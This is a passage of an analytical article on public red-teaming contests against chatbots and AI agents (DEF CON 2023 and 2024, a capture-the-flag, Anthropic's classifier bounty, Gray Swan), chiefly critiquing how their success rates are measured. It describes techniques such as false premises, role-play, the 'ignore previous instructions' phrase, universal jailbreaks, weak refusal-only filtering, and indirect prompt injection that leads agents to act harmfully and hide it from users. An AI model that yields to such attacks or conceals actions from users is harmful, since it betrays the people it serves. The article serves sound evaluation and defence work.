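The 76 percent figure for maths is the share of submissions that were accepted, not the share of sums the chatbots got wrong. Participants could ask as many questions as they liked and submit only the conversation with a mistake in it. If someone holds 100 conversations, submits ten and has two accepted, 20 percent of their submissions succeeded but only 2 percent of their conversations did.

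The rates also depend on how well participants could judge their own submissions. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that a sum is wrong, but it is much harder to tell whether a chatbot has excused forced labour or only described the arguments people make for it. The 20 percent rate for human rights abuses may mean that the models were hard to manipulate, that participants submitted answers the graders found harmless, or both.

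ITPro Today concludes that the chatbots were hard to trick into breaking their rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies. The table mostly supports this, but more than half of the submissions succeeded in two of the most popular rule-breaking tasks, which were to extract the credit card number and to talk a model into granting administrator rights at a fictional company. No developer would have trained a model to protect that particular card number, so its only protection was presumably an instruction placed ahead of the user's text. A model that failed to follow that instruction could still be very reluctant to defend child labour.

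### False premises and known tricks

ITPro Today reports that the most reliable way to make a chatbot go wrong was to ask a question that contained a false claim. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the global economy. The chatbot replied that the country had large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. Familiar tricks, such as asking the chatbot to play a kindly grandmother, mostly failed.

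The organisers' own summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), is more favourable to role-play, listing it and requests for stories among the successful strategies. Axios reports that prompts opening with a role for the chatbot worked in 9.8 percent of 2,413 attempts. That is below the 15.5 percent success rate for all conversations, if the organisers counted attempts and conversations in the same way. Asking the chatbot to explain its reasoning step by step worked in 28 percent of 175 attempts.

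These rates do not show which technique works better, because people used the techniques for different purposes. A false premise suits tasks where the goal is to get a false statement, and some of those tasks were among the easiest. Role-play is more useful against a guardrail. A fair comparison would need people to try both techniques on the same task and model.

The finding about false premises still matters because people who aren't trying to trick a chatbot also hold false beliefs. Someone who thinks Qatar leads the world in iron could ask the same question and come away more convinced. Chowdhury argued that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe.

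One well-known trick, telling the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, failed in all 580 tries. This doesn't prove that it never works. If the true success rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of 580 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁸⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper bound for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/580) ≈ 0.0052

If the trick worked more than about 0.5 percent of the time, a run of 580 failures would be quite surprising.

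The tries were probably not independent, though. One person may have repeated the same words several times in a conversation, and words that failed on a model once were likely to fail on it again. If, to take an extreme case, the 580 tries came in 58 groups of ten and all the tries in a group were bound to turn out the same way, there would be only 58 independent results, and the upper bound would rise to 5 percent.

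Pooling eight models also hides differences between them. If the tries were spread evenly, each model faced about 72. With no successes in 72 tries, the upper bound on the trick's success rate against any one model would be about 4 percent, even if the tries were independent.

### Speed, points and invention

Salvaggio wrote a few days later that the incentives seemed to encourage "speed and practicing known attack patterns". He had expected a room full of hackers to look for new kinds of attack. The organisers provided a list of known attacks that beginners could use to score, while anyone who spent the 50 minutes developing a new method risked leaving with no points. People who returned could also quickly retype solutions from earlier sessions, and Salvaggio says some did.

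The winners' scores support him. Ho's best account had 21 accepted submissions, or one every 2.4 minutes if they came from a single session. Those submissions averaged 24 points, and the runner-up's averaged 23. The third-place account had 360 points from 18 accepted submissions, an average of exactly 20. Salvaggio says a beginner task was worth about 20 points, so that player seems to have reached the top three by completing only beginner tasks.

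Participants also concentrated on a few tasks. Six of the 21 accounted for half of all conversations. The credit card task had the most, with 2,350, while the overcorrection task had 191. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises, including this contest, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They found that crowds with little time tended to choose risks that were easy to demonstrate, so more complex ones might go untested. Their account of the contest is not fully reliable, since they describe participants at live events as limited to one task each, but the number of conversations per task supports their conclusion.

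The points partly compensated for difficulty. The geography task, which CyberScoop reports was for beginners, gave 20 points and had a 61 percent success rate, so a submission earned 12.2 points on average. The task about less valuable groups had a 24 percent success rate, so if it gave the 50 points for bias, a submission earned 12 points on average. A hard task could therefore earn about as much per submission as an easy one, but producing a conversation to submit could take much longer.

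Another task, meant to encourage invention, asked participants to get a harmful response without using any technique from the organisers' handout. It drew 678 conversations, slightly more than the 643 for the task of copying a known attack. However, any technique missing from the handout qualified, so many attempts at the invention task may have used methods already circulating online.

Salvaggio suggested removing the time limit and letting small groups work together on a single new attack, though he accepted that this might have produced nothing. Cattell instead advises future organisers to allow only one turn on the easier tasks, so that a participant would have to come up with 12 different ideas rather than try the same one 12 times. Conversations at DEF CON averaged 10.29 turns, and he thinks long ones let people keep pressing a model until it complies. Both men want more variety. Cattell's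 rule would be easier to run in a crowded room, but it would exclude attacks that need a long conversation.

Later that August, while analysis was still under way, Alan Mislove of the White House science office wrote that the contest had shown outside red-teaming to be an effective way to identify novel risks. But in May 2025, Cattell wrote in the AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* that the 2023 format "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws" or to insights into improving the models. Cattell's assessment deserves more weight because he wrote it after the data were public and had reason to be proud of the event, though he was also promoting a new format. The AI Village had already changed the rules in 2024 to reward evidence of repeated failures instead of single examples.

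Later research suggests that the wording of the tasks may have affected the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions. They gave these to an AI attacker and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples of harm also led to more successful attacks, while those with explicit definitions led to fewer.

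The attacker in those tests was a program, and the researchers kept time limits fixed and did not study prizes, so the results cannot show how people in Las Vegas would have behaved under different rules. They do support the study's more general point that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. A contest with 21 set tasks was unlikely to reveal much about harms outside those tasks.

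### The case for breadth

The organisers mainly wanted a wider range of people to test the models. SeedAI brought 220 community college students and others from 18 states, and the nonprofit Black Tech Street led more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Greenwood, a historic neighbourhood in Tulsa. Carson argued that people from different backgrounds use language and reason differently, so they will say different things to a chatbot. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that companies can't red-team "at scale" on their own, even with a large internal team.

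Several participants used their own knowledge to find problems. Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts organisation in Tulsa, asked about William H. Murray, an important figure in Oklahoma's early history. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his role in passing racist Jim Crow laws. A tester who knew nothing about Murray would probably have thought the answer was good. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student from Germany, found the models more likely to state false information confidently in German than in English. In another case, a model discriminated against a job candidate because of caste.

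Salvaggio agreed that this was valuable. He described himself as "the worst audience" for the contest because his background was the same as that of most white male engineers in San Francisco. His complaint was that the game did too little to encourage the discoveries that a varied crowd could make. (He also questioned whether the public should be doing this work for the companies at all.)

He seems to have been right about that. The task on differences between languages, where a German speaker had an obvious advantage, attracted only 414 conversations, or 2.4 percent of the total, and the organisers had rated it as expert level. Moreno's discovery was also awkward to score, because the task on political misinformation required a false statement, and the main problem with the answer about Murray was what it left out.

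The examples show that local knowledge can reveal failures others would miss, but not how much the contest gained from the variety of its participants. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the failures that different groups found in the same amount of time. Variety also makes grading harder, as Cattell learned at Howard. If a contest invites people for knowledge the organisers lack, it needs graders with that knowledge too.

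### What carries over to later models

The contest cannot show which company's guardrails worked best, because the data do not identify the vendors and the systems were not equivalent. According to the organisers' report, some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete services with extra layers of protection. CyberScoop reports that one model had few or no safeguards. The agreements with the companies were likely to keep comparisons between them out of the report.

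The pooled rate could therefore differ from the rate for every one of the eight models. If conversations were spread evenly across the models, a success rate of 15.5 percent could mean that they all failed about equally often, or that one failed in 80 percent of conversations and the other seven in about 6 percent. Participants could switch models freely, so anyone who found a weak one had a good reason to stay with it, which would push the pooled rate up.

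The rates don't show how often current models fail. Developers have replaced the models and changed the guardrails, and nobody can match an unnamed 2023 model to its successor. This applies to the low rates as much as the high ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to find a risk does not show that it is low, especially when testers have limited access or resources, and the contest's participants had only 50 minutes each.

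Newer tests of named systems are much more informative. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers in the United States attacked OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Mini, and could refine their attacks as they went. They succeeded in 36.2 percent of tasks but only 1.5 percent of attempts, because they made about 33 attempts per task. Against a version with extra training, they succeeded in 11.7 percent of tasks, and adding an output monitor reduced this to 7.1 percent. These figures show how much each change helped and how persistent an attacker had to be. The 15.5 percent from DEF CON can't be compared with the per-task or per-attempt rates, because it was measured per conversation, and a conversation was neither a single attempt nor everything one person tried on a task.

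The contest's prompts are more useful today than its percentages because researchers can put them to a named model many times and count the failures. But researchers need to know what the released data contain. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) used 6,399 examples from the contest. That is close to the number of submissions and far below the 17,469 conversations, so the set may leave out most of the attempts that participants gave up on. If so, it would be a poor basis for estimating how often attacks fail.

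Creo and colleagues also read a sample of conversations from this contest, its 2024 successor and a website where people shared ChatGPT conversations. Most were general questions or tests of what the system could do, not jailbreak attempts. That makes sense for a contest that awarded points for getting a chatbot to make an arithmetic mistake. Their software counted a jailbreak as successful only if both the user's text and the chatbot's were toxic, so it would class a conversation as normal if the user obtained a credit card number by asking politely.

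The organisers described a difficulty that is not specific to any one model. Axios quotes them as writing that "it is hard to distinguish an attack from acceptable use", since there is nothing wrong with asking a chatbot for a story. The contest could not measure how many novelists a stricter chatbot would refuse to help, because participants earned points for harmless requests that a chatbot refused only in the overcorrection task, which the fewest people tried.

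## The DEF CON bounty of 2024: from single failures to documented flaws

In August 2024, the AI Village held its second public contest, Generative Red Team 2, in which hackers tested the Open Language Model (OLMo) from the Allen Institute for AI. To win a full bounty, they had to show that the model's public documentation was wrong or incomplete, which was harder than getting a single bad answer.

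In *To Err is AI* (2024), McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, several of whom organised or judged the event, count 495 participants, 200 reports and $7,400 in bounties from a pool of $10,000. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* gives a total of $7,850, paid to 48 people. Neither source explains the $450 difference, which would cover nine of the smallest bounties. On either total, one man won about 30 percent of the money.

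### Vulnerabilities and flaws

In computer security, a vulnerability is a specific weakness that an attacker can exploit, and one working example is often enough to prove that it exists. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that this standard suits machine learning badly, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. A report of an easy way to get emails past a spam filter is much more useful to its developer than a report that the filter missed one email. Cattell et al. propose the word "flaw" for unexpected behaviour that falls outside a model's documented intent and scope.

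The number of possible failures is another reason to separate the two terms. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024), in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, point out that a widely used model could refuse 99 percent of the prompts that invite toxic answers and still produce toxic text billions of times. If each prompt that produced toxic text counted as a vulnerability, the operator might have to report them all separately, even if they shared a cause.

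A flaw doesn't require an attacker. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues cite two incidents in which lawyers submitted court papers containing cases that a chatbot had invented. Nobody had exploited a weakness, but the invented cases harmed the clients and the courts.

One example can still be enough to show a flaw if the developer has promised that a model never does something, but not if the developer has promised only that the model avoids it 95 percent of the time. Cattell and colleagues also accept that some failures are serious enough for a developer to act on the first one.

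### Attacking the model card

People can report a flaw as a departure from a model's intended use only if somebody has written that use down. Model cards often list benchmark scores without a statement of what the model is for, so the organisers wrote a new card for the contest. In it, they described OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model and said that WildGuard, a separate model that checks prompts and answers, would prevent harmful uses.

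They deliberately made these claims too ambitious and left out details that they thought a good card should include. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* promised a bounty for any report that led to a change in the documentation. It suggested looking for hazardous uses, such as planning a scuba dive, and for groups the benchmarks had overlooked, such as the Māori.

The judges' three criteria were significance, evidence and consistency. Significance meant that the behaviour violated the card. Evidence meant that the participant had collected enough data and could explain how they had chosen and altered the prompts. Sources differ on consistency. McGregor and colleagues summarise it as whether the behaviour violates the documentation, but AI Village's *Rubric* defines it as whether published tests already covered the behaviour. Participants could contradict an existing test, but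 they needed stronger proof than for something nobody had tested.

The number of accepted reports therefore depended as much on the model card as on OLMo. If the organisers had written a modest, detailed card for the same model, participants would have had fewer false claims to find.

### Why the bounties changed

Most participants tried to get past the guardrails, and many early reports contained a single jailbreak. This was weak evidence because, as AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out, even a model that behaves properly 99 percent of the time will fail about once in 100 attempts.

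Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how far persistence alone can go. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, which had reported a 31 percent success rate on Meta's Llama 2 with one attempt each. They then sent each request 50 times, without any jailbreak and with the model's randomness turned up. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. (Some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.)

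After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the bounty tenfold to $500 for reports that required a change to the card. They added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that violated it, so that beginners could still win something. The judges went back through the existing reports and paid more than 20 of these small bounties, mostly for jailbreaks.

Anyone with one working trick could then apply it to many subjects and collect $50 each time. The prize pool would have covered only 200 such payments. At the end of the first day, the judges ruled that single jailbreaks could no longer win the $50 bounty. A jailbreak could still earn $500, but only with evidence of a more general failure.

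### From proofs of concept to a measured weakness

McGregor and colleagues describe an unnamed "security engineer" who struggled with these rules but became the top earner. He is almost certainly Farley, whose *Generative Red Team 2 Review* reports the same winnings of $2,350 and the same prize for the best body of work. The total came from two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and the $1,000 prize.

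Farley, who was used to reporting weaknesses in websites and was fairly new to language models, submitted six reports on the first day. The judges asked him to quote the claim he was disputing and to compare the failure rate on the model card with the one he had observed. He didn't know what a model card was, so he went to their table to ask.

When single jailbreaks were no longer eligible, he worked until three in the morning, running 20 prompts 25 times each. The judges wanted more data, so he added prompts and reported what hadn't worked as well as what had. A warning was then added to the card that a certain way of altering prompts could reduce the refusal rate for malicious requests from 90 percent to between 66 and 72 percent, making failures about three times as common.

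This warning is far more useful to a developer than a single jailbreak because it identifies a type of input and estimates how much that input weakens the guardrails. The developer can then test whether a later version has fixed the problem. Farley won his second $500 for finding that OLMo answered 35 percent of a varied set of cybercrime requests and at least half of the requests in one narrower group. Another of his reports failed because he ran out of time to count the results.

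McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the first $50 bounties, and would not have produced his best work if the judges had kept accepting single jailbreaks.

### The invented laws

The other participant McGregor and colleagues follow is a policy researcher who won the prize for the best single report. The description matches Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who has written for the centre about his entry. He began with a jailbreak, which earned him a bounty, but the new rules then confused him. After talking to an organiser, he realised that he was supposed to attack the model card more than the model.

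The card made broad claims about OLMo's abilities and didn't mention legal advice. Shea-Blymyer remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble by using ChatGPT for research, so he tried to get OLMo to agree with common misconceptions about the law. This worked, but he had to read each answer closely to confirm the mistake.

He then asked about laws that did not exist. In one prompt he posed as a lawyer with a case about food trucks and asked for a summary of Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill". OLMo gave a bill number and described the bill's purpose. Any summary had to be made up, so a judge could recognise the error without knowing much about Nevada law.

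A participant in the 2023 contest had scored with a single conversation, using a similar false premise about Qatar's iron production. Shea-Blymyer submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each worked, and the judges told him to submit 20. He wrote 12 more about other invented documents. The organisers then added a note to the card that OLMo might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

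His report shows that OLMo readily invented laws when a prompt referred to fictitious ones. It doesn't establish how often the model was wrong about real statutes, which would need a separate set of questions. The risk was not entirely new to the developer, the Allen Institute, which had already ruled out legal advice in other documentation that the participants had not seen.

The change to the model card also left the model itself as it was. McGregor and colleagues write that the change "substantially reduces the likelihood" of similar harm by responsible users, but they give no measurements. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot with legal research may never open its model card and see the warning.

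McGregor and colleagues also question whether developers should keep adding such warnings. A developer can claim that a model suits everything and rule out uses as people discover they are dangerous, or list the uses it has tested and treat the rest as unsupported. The second approach would have excluded legal advice from the start. It would also make a general-purpose model look much less general, which may be why few developers take it. They expect the best solution to combine the two.

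### Testing a 95 percent claim

Shea-Blymyer quotes another claim from the card: that OLMo would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Suppose a participant sends 200 such questions and the model answers 20 of them. If the true failure rate is 5 percent, the expected number of failures and its standard deviation, a measure of the usual variation, are:

expected failures = 200 × 0.05 = 10

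standard deviation = √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1

Twenty failures is more than three standard deviations above the expected number. The probability of getting 20 or more is about 0.27 percent, and it is even lower if the true refusal rate is above 95 percent. This appears to be strong evidence against the card.

The calculation assumes that the 200 questions are a random sample of the questions the claim covers. Suppose the claim covers 10,000 questions and OLMo refuses 9,600 of them, so the claim is true. A participant who finds out what the 400 answered questions have in common could choose 200 of them and report a failure rate of 100 percent. The arithmetic would be correct, but the rate would describe only the questions the participant picked.

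Chouldechova and colleagues make this point about attack success rates in general. A success rate estimates something in a wider population, so a tester has to specify which prompts make up that population, what counts as success and what the attacker is allowed to do. Bounty participants have an incentive to look for prompts that make the model fail rather than to sample prompts at random.

Repeated prompts are not independent tests, and the same was true of the 580 failed tries in 2023. If the participant draws only 20 questions at random, runs each one ten times and always gets the same result for a given question, two bad questions produce 20 failures. The chance of drawing at least two is about 26 percent, so 20 failures would no longer be surprising. The judges therefore had good reason to ask for more prompts as well as more runs.

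The number of participants also matters. If each of the 495 participants had run a fair test with 200 random questions, and the failure rate was exactly 5 percent, there would be about a 73 percent chance that at least one of them would see 20 or more failures. If only that person sent in a report, the judges would see a result that had a 1-in-375 chance of occurring in a single test, and they might not realise how many other tests had been run.

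Mistakes in grading can have the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that a judge, human or automatic, will report on average:

reported rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of acceptable answers wrongly counted × (1 − true rate))

A judge that catches every real failure but also counts 5 percent of the acceptable answers as failures will overstate the failure rate. For a model that meets the claim with a true rate of 5 percent, the reported rate is 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0975, or 19.5 failures in 200. This risk was real at DEF CON, where McGregor and colleagues found that the automatic scoring tools caused enough confusion to outweigh their benefit. Participants could not label the answers by hand in the software, so they had to describe their judgments in the text of the report.

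A participant can avoid much of this by making a narrower claim. Farley warned about what happened to refusals when users altered their prompts, not about how often OLMo failed in general use. Someone can test that effect by running the same requests with and without the alteration and comparing the results. The requests don't have to represent everything people ask, although the size of the effect may differ for other requests.

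Shea-Blymyer asks whether a card would need updating if the model refused only 90 percent of toxic questions about left-handed people. The advertised average of 95 percent could still be accurate if those questions made up a tenth of the total and the model refused about 95.6 percent of the rest. But a left-handed user would face twice the advertised failure rate. Whether this counts as a flaw depends on whether the card promises an average or a minimum for every group, which no statistical test can settle.

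### A filter that only asked for a refusal

While processing reports, the judges discovered that the system was more vulnerable to jailbreaks than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged something as harmful, the software sent the request to OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than replacing OLMo's answer with a fixed refusal. OLMo could fail to follow that instruction.

WildGuard's published results came from a stricter arrangement. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) paired it with a different language model, Tulu 2, and inserted a refusal whenever WildGuard detected harm. On 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 79.8 to 2.4 percent. The model wrongly refused one of 250 harmless prompts (0.4 percent). Someone who knew these figures could easily have expected similar protection at DEF CON.

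A made-up example shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose the filter flags 97 percent of attacks and every attack it misses succeeds. If the system returns a fixed refusal whenever the filter flags an attack, 3 percent get through. If the filter only prompts the model to refuse, and the model does so 90 percent of the time, another 9.7 percent get through (0.97 × 0.10), for a total of 12.7 percent. The second system fails about four times as often, even though its filter is just as accurate.

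McGregor and colleagues don't report how much the setting weakened the system. They could estimate this by rerunning the event's prompts with a fixed refusal. Without that comparison, a successful jailbreak from the contest could mean that WildGuard missed the attack, or that WildGuard caught it and OLMo answered anyway. Fixing the first problem would require a better filter, while fixing the second might require only a change to the software connecting the two models.

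Participants didn't know about the setting, so they couldn't distinguish these cases either. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation should describe the whole system's performance, since small changes in how the parts fit together can affect its safety. This was one of the event's most useful findings, although no participant was looking for it.

### Complete logs

The contest software recorded every prompt and answer, including attempts that participants left out of their reports. Judges could therefore check whether someone had shown them ten failures and hidden 990 refusals. In several cases, spot checks showed that a participant's argument did not match the data.

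The logs covered only the contest's own systems. OLMo and WildGuard are both public, so a participant could have practised elsewhere and arrived with prompts that were likely to work. Farley came with jailbreaks that a friend had been researching before the convention. The logs include attempts that might otherwise go unreported, and can show that a prompt failed 12 times in 20, but they can't show whether that prompt was representative.

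McGregor and colleagues say that most participants collected their data through a simple web page. CSET (2024) reports that everyone used Inspect, a more complex testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute, but McGregor and colleagues are more likely to be right because they processed the submissions. Inspect could run hundreds of prompts automatically, but Farley and his friend were reluctant to learn the notebook software it required and needed help from the institute's staff.

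### The work of judging

McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a scientific argument and each decision to a small peer review. Reviewing 200 reports would take 100 hours even at half an hour each, and many came back for further rounds. The judges began with quick checks and read a report in full only if it passed them. They returned most reports at this stage, most often because the participant had demonstrated a known type of failure once without showing that it was systematic.

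They also explained in person what a good report needed. Both prizewinners improved their work through these conversations, so a bounty that offered only an online form might have received much weaker reports from the same people. McGregor and colleagues recommend publishing examples of successful reports and using participants' past records to filter submissions. Filtering by past record would save time, but it could also shut out newcomers like the top earner, who, according to the *Almanack*, had never heard of model evaluations before the event.

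Some decisions needed specialist knowledge. The judges consulted legal experts and had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance. In other cases, the harm depended on why the user wanted the information, or on the culture, since a depiction of a religious figure could be taboo in one and welcome in another. Participants who disagreed with a decision could appeal to independent experts. Cattell and colleagues consider this essential because a developer has an interest in rejecting reports about its own model.

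McGregor and colleagues admit that they may have coped partly because the participants were so alike. Most were hackers with similar interests, and the great majority of reports concerned the content filter. Few participants tested whether OLMo gave harmless answers that contradicted the card, so the event also provided little evidence about overblocking.

On the second day, the organisers required reports in English because the judges had trouble grading answers in Japanese and Korean. This made the workload manageable but excluded language-specific failures like the one a German speaker had found in 2023. McGregor and colleagues advise organisations that can't judge reports about a use to consider prohibiting it. By that standard, OLMo's model card should probably have ruled out use in Japanese and Korean.

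## Prize contests since 2025: solve rates and what they measure

The judges of the 2024 bounty had to weigh the evidence in each report. Most of the large prize contests since then have set fixed targets and used software to check whether a participant has hit one. This lets organisers score thousands of attempts and publish percentages, but some are percentages of participants and others are percentages of attempts.

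### Eleven tasks in ten days

In September 2025, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, and Hack The Box, which runs hacking courses and competitions, held a ten-day capture-the-flag contest called ai_gon3_rogu3. Players who completed a task received a short code, the flag, to submit as proof. The 11 tasks involved fictional AI services. In one, players had to make an AI misjudge the priority of a support ticket, and in the last they had to extract private performance reviews.

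Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, count 504 registrants and 217 active players. Of the active players, 213 solved the introductory task (98.2 percent) and 74 solved the last one (34.1 percent). But "active" means that a player solved at least one task, so someone who tried the introductory task for all ten days without solving it would count as inactive. The success rate among people who tried that task could be as low as 42.3 percent, if all 504 registrants tried it.

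The rate for the last task also changes a great deal with the choice of players:

| Players included | Number | Solved the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who registered | 504 | 14.7% |
| Everyone who solved at least one task | 217 | 34.1% |
| Everyone who opened the last task | 170 | 43.5% |
| Everyone who solved the other ten tasks | 123 | 58.5% |

The last row is calculated from the published counts of 72 players who finished all 11 tasks and 51 who finished all but the last. Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that defences with several steps remained robust, which is generous given that more than half of the strongest players solved the last task in ten days or less.

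### Why a share of players is not a failure rate

All four percentages count players who eventually succeeded. A player who solved the task with one message counts the same as a player who needed 500. If each message has the same chance p of succeeding, and messages are independent, the chance that a player solves the task within n messages is:

chance of solving = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a guardrail has a 1 percent chance of failing on each message, about 98 percent of players will solve the task if they all send 400 messages, but only about 34 percent will if they all give up after 42. These are roughly the solve rates for the first and last tasks in the contest, though in this example the guardrail is the same and only the number of messages differs. Real players learn from their failures, so their messages are not independent, but persistence still raises the share who succeed.

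The contest's logs contain 2,116 task launches and 1,772 successful flags. Bozdemir and colleagues infer that about 16 percent of sessions ended without a solution. The other 84 percent is not a success rate per attempt, because a player could send many messages after launching a task once.

They also found that players did better at manipulating an AI's output than at extracting data (on average, 82.5 percent of active players succeeded, compared with 74.6 percent), and suggest that tricking a model is easier than getting secrets out of it. However, there were only two manipulation tasks, and the nine extraction tasks included the difficult last one. Without it, the extraction average rises to 79.7 percent and the gap shrinks from 7.9 percentage points to 2.8. A contest with one hard manipulation task could easily have produced the opposite result.

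### Anthropic's classifier test

Anthropic's public test, held from February 3 to 10, 2025, had the narrower purpose of finding out whether anyone could get past its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The test had eight levels, each with a forbidden question that participants had to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer.

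According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system, an average of nearly 900 each. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a single "universal" jailbreak. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal jailbreak, and two used several jailbreaks.

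The success rate of about 1 percent, from dividing four teams by 339 participants, is a poor measure of the protection. Some participants may have sent only a few messages, and a team can have several members. More importantly, whoever finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who couldn't have found one themselves. For a filter meant to keep weapons information from everyone, the useful results are that a universal jailbreak existed and that somebody found it within a week.

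The protection also had drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the original system needed 23 percent more computing and refused 0.38 percent of production traffic, which limited its practical use. That figure includes correct refusals, so mistaken ones made up at most 0.38 percent of traffic. The rate of mistaken refusals could still have been much higher for some users, such as chemistry teachers, because most people never ask about anything close to the forbidden subjects.

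### Later classifiers and bounties

Cunningham and colleagues ran bounty tests on four later systems. The first was a version of the previous design, and the second was a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. The third uses less compute by having a small classifier pass suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The fourth was a production system whose first check uses the protected model's internal calculations. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

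| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries by testers | Jailbreaks per 100,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The production system's safeguards need only 3.5 percent as much computing as the previous design's. Cunningham and colleagues also emphasise that its refusal rate of 0.05 percent is far below the original 0.38 percent. But their figures show that most of this reduction did not come from the new design, because their version of the previous one refused only 0.073 percent. The production system refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

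The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the rates suggest. If the production system were exactly as vulnerable as the previous design, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. Testers' queries are also far from independent, and the bounty rules and questions changed between systems, which makes the rates harder to compare.

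In the bounty for the system with two classifiers in sequence, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that one attack got 92 to 100 percent of a small set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest classifier on three later Claude models.

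### Gray Swan's arenas

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests on the Arena, a public website that opened in September 2024. At first, the targets were mostly chatbots. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), chief executive Matt Fredrikson said that participants broke some open models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, he said, but clever participants could usually break them within about a day.

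The company's large contests since then have targeted agents, AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. In March and April 2025, participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, trying, for example, to make them leak private records or take forbidden actions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports three success rates for this contest. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, a rate of 3.4 percent per attempt. The average rate calculated from user sessions was 12.7 percent, presumably higher because one session could contain several attempts. The third rate is 100 percent, because every model failed at least once on every type of misbehaviour tested.

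Attacks succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions when participants hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a log file, compared with 5.7 percent when they addressed the agent directly. Gray Swan devoted its next big contest, in the last quarter of 2025, to the hidden kind of attack, which is called indirect prompt injection. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly all the scenarios, hide this from the user, who would see only the agent's final message. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models.

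Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attempts. The success rate was 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of those submitted. The rate for all attempts ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios included in the final results, and against Claude in 13 of them.

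The successful attacks on Claude were clustered in fewer scenarios than its overall rate would suggest. Claude faced about 12,000 attempts, or some 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5 percent chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they should have broken Claude at least once in about 80 percent of the scenarios, or roughly 30 of the 37, but they did so in only 13. Some scenarios may have been much weaker than others, or participants may have concentrated on scenarios where they had already succeeded. A developer would want to know which, because the first explanation points to particular weaknesses it could fix.

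Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to provoke, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. But the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made them weaker than they are in normal use.

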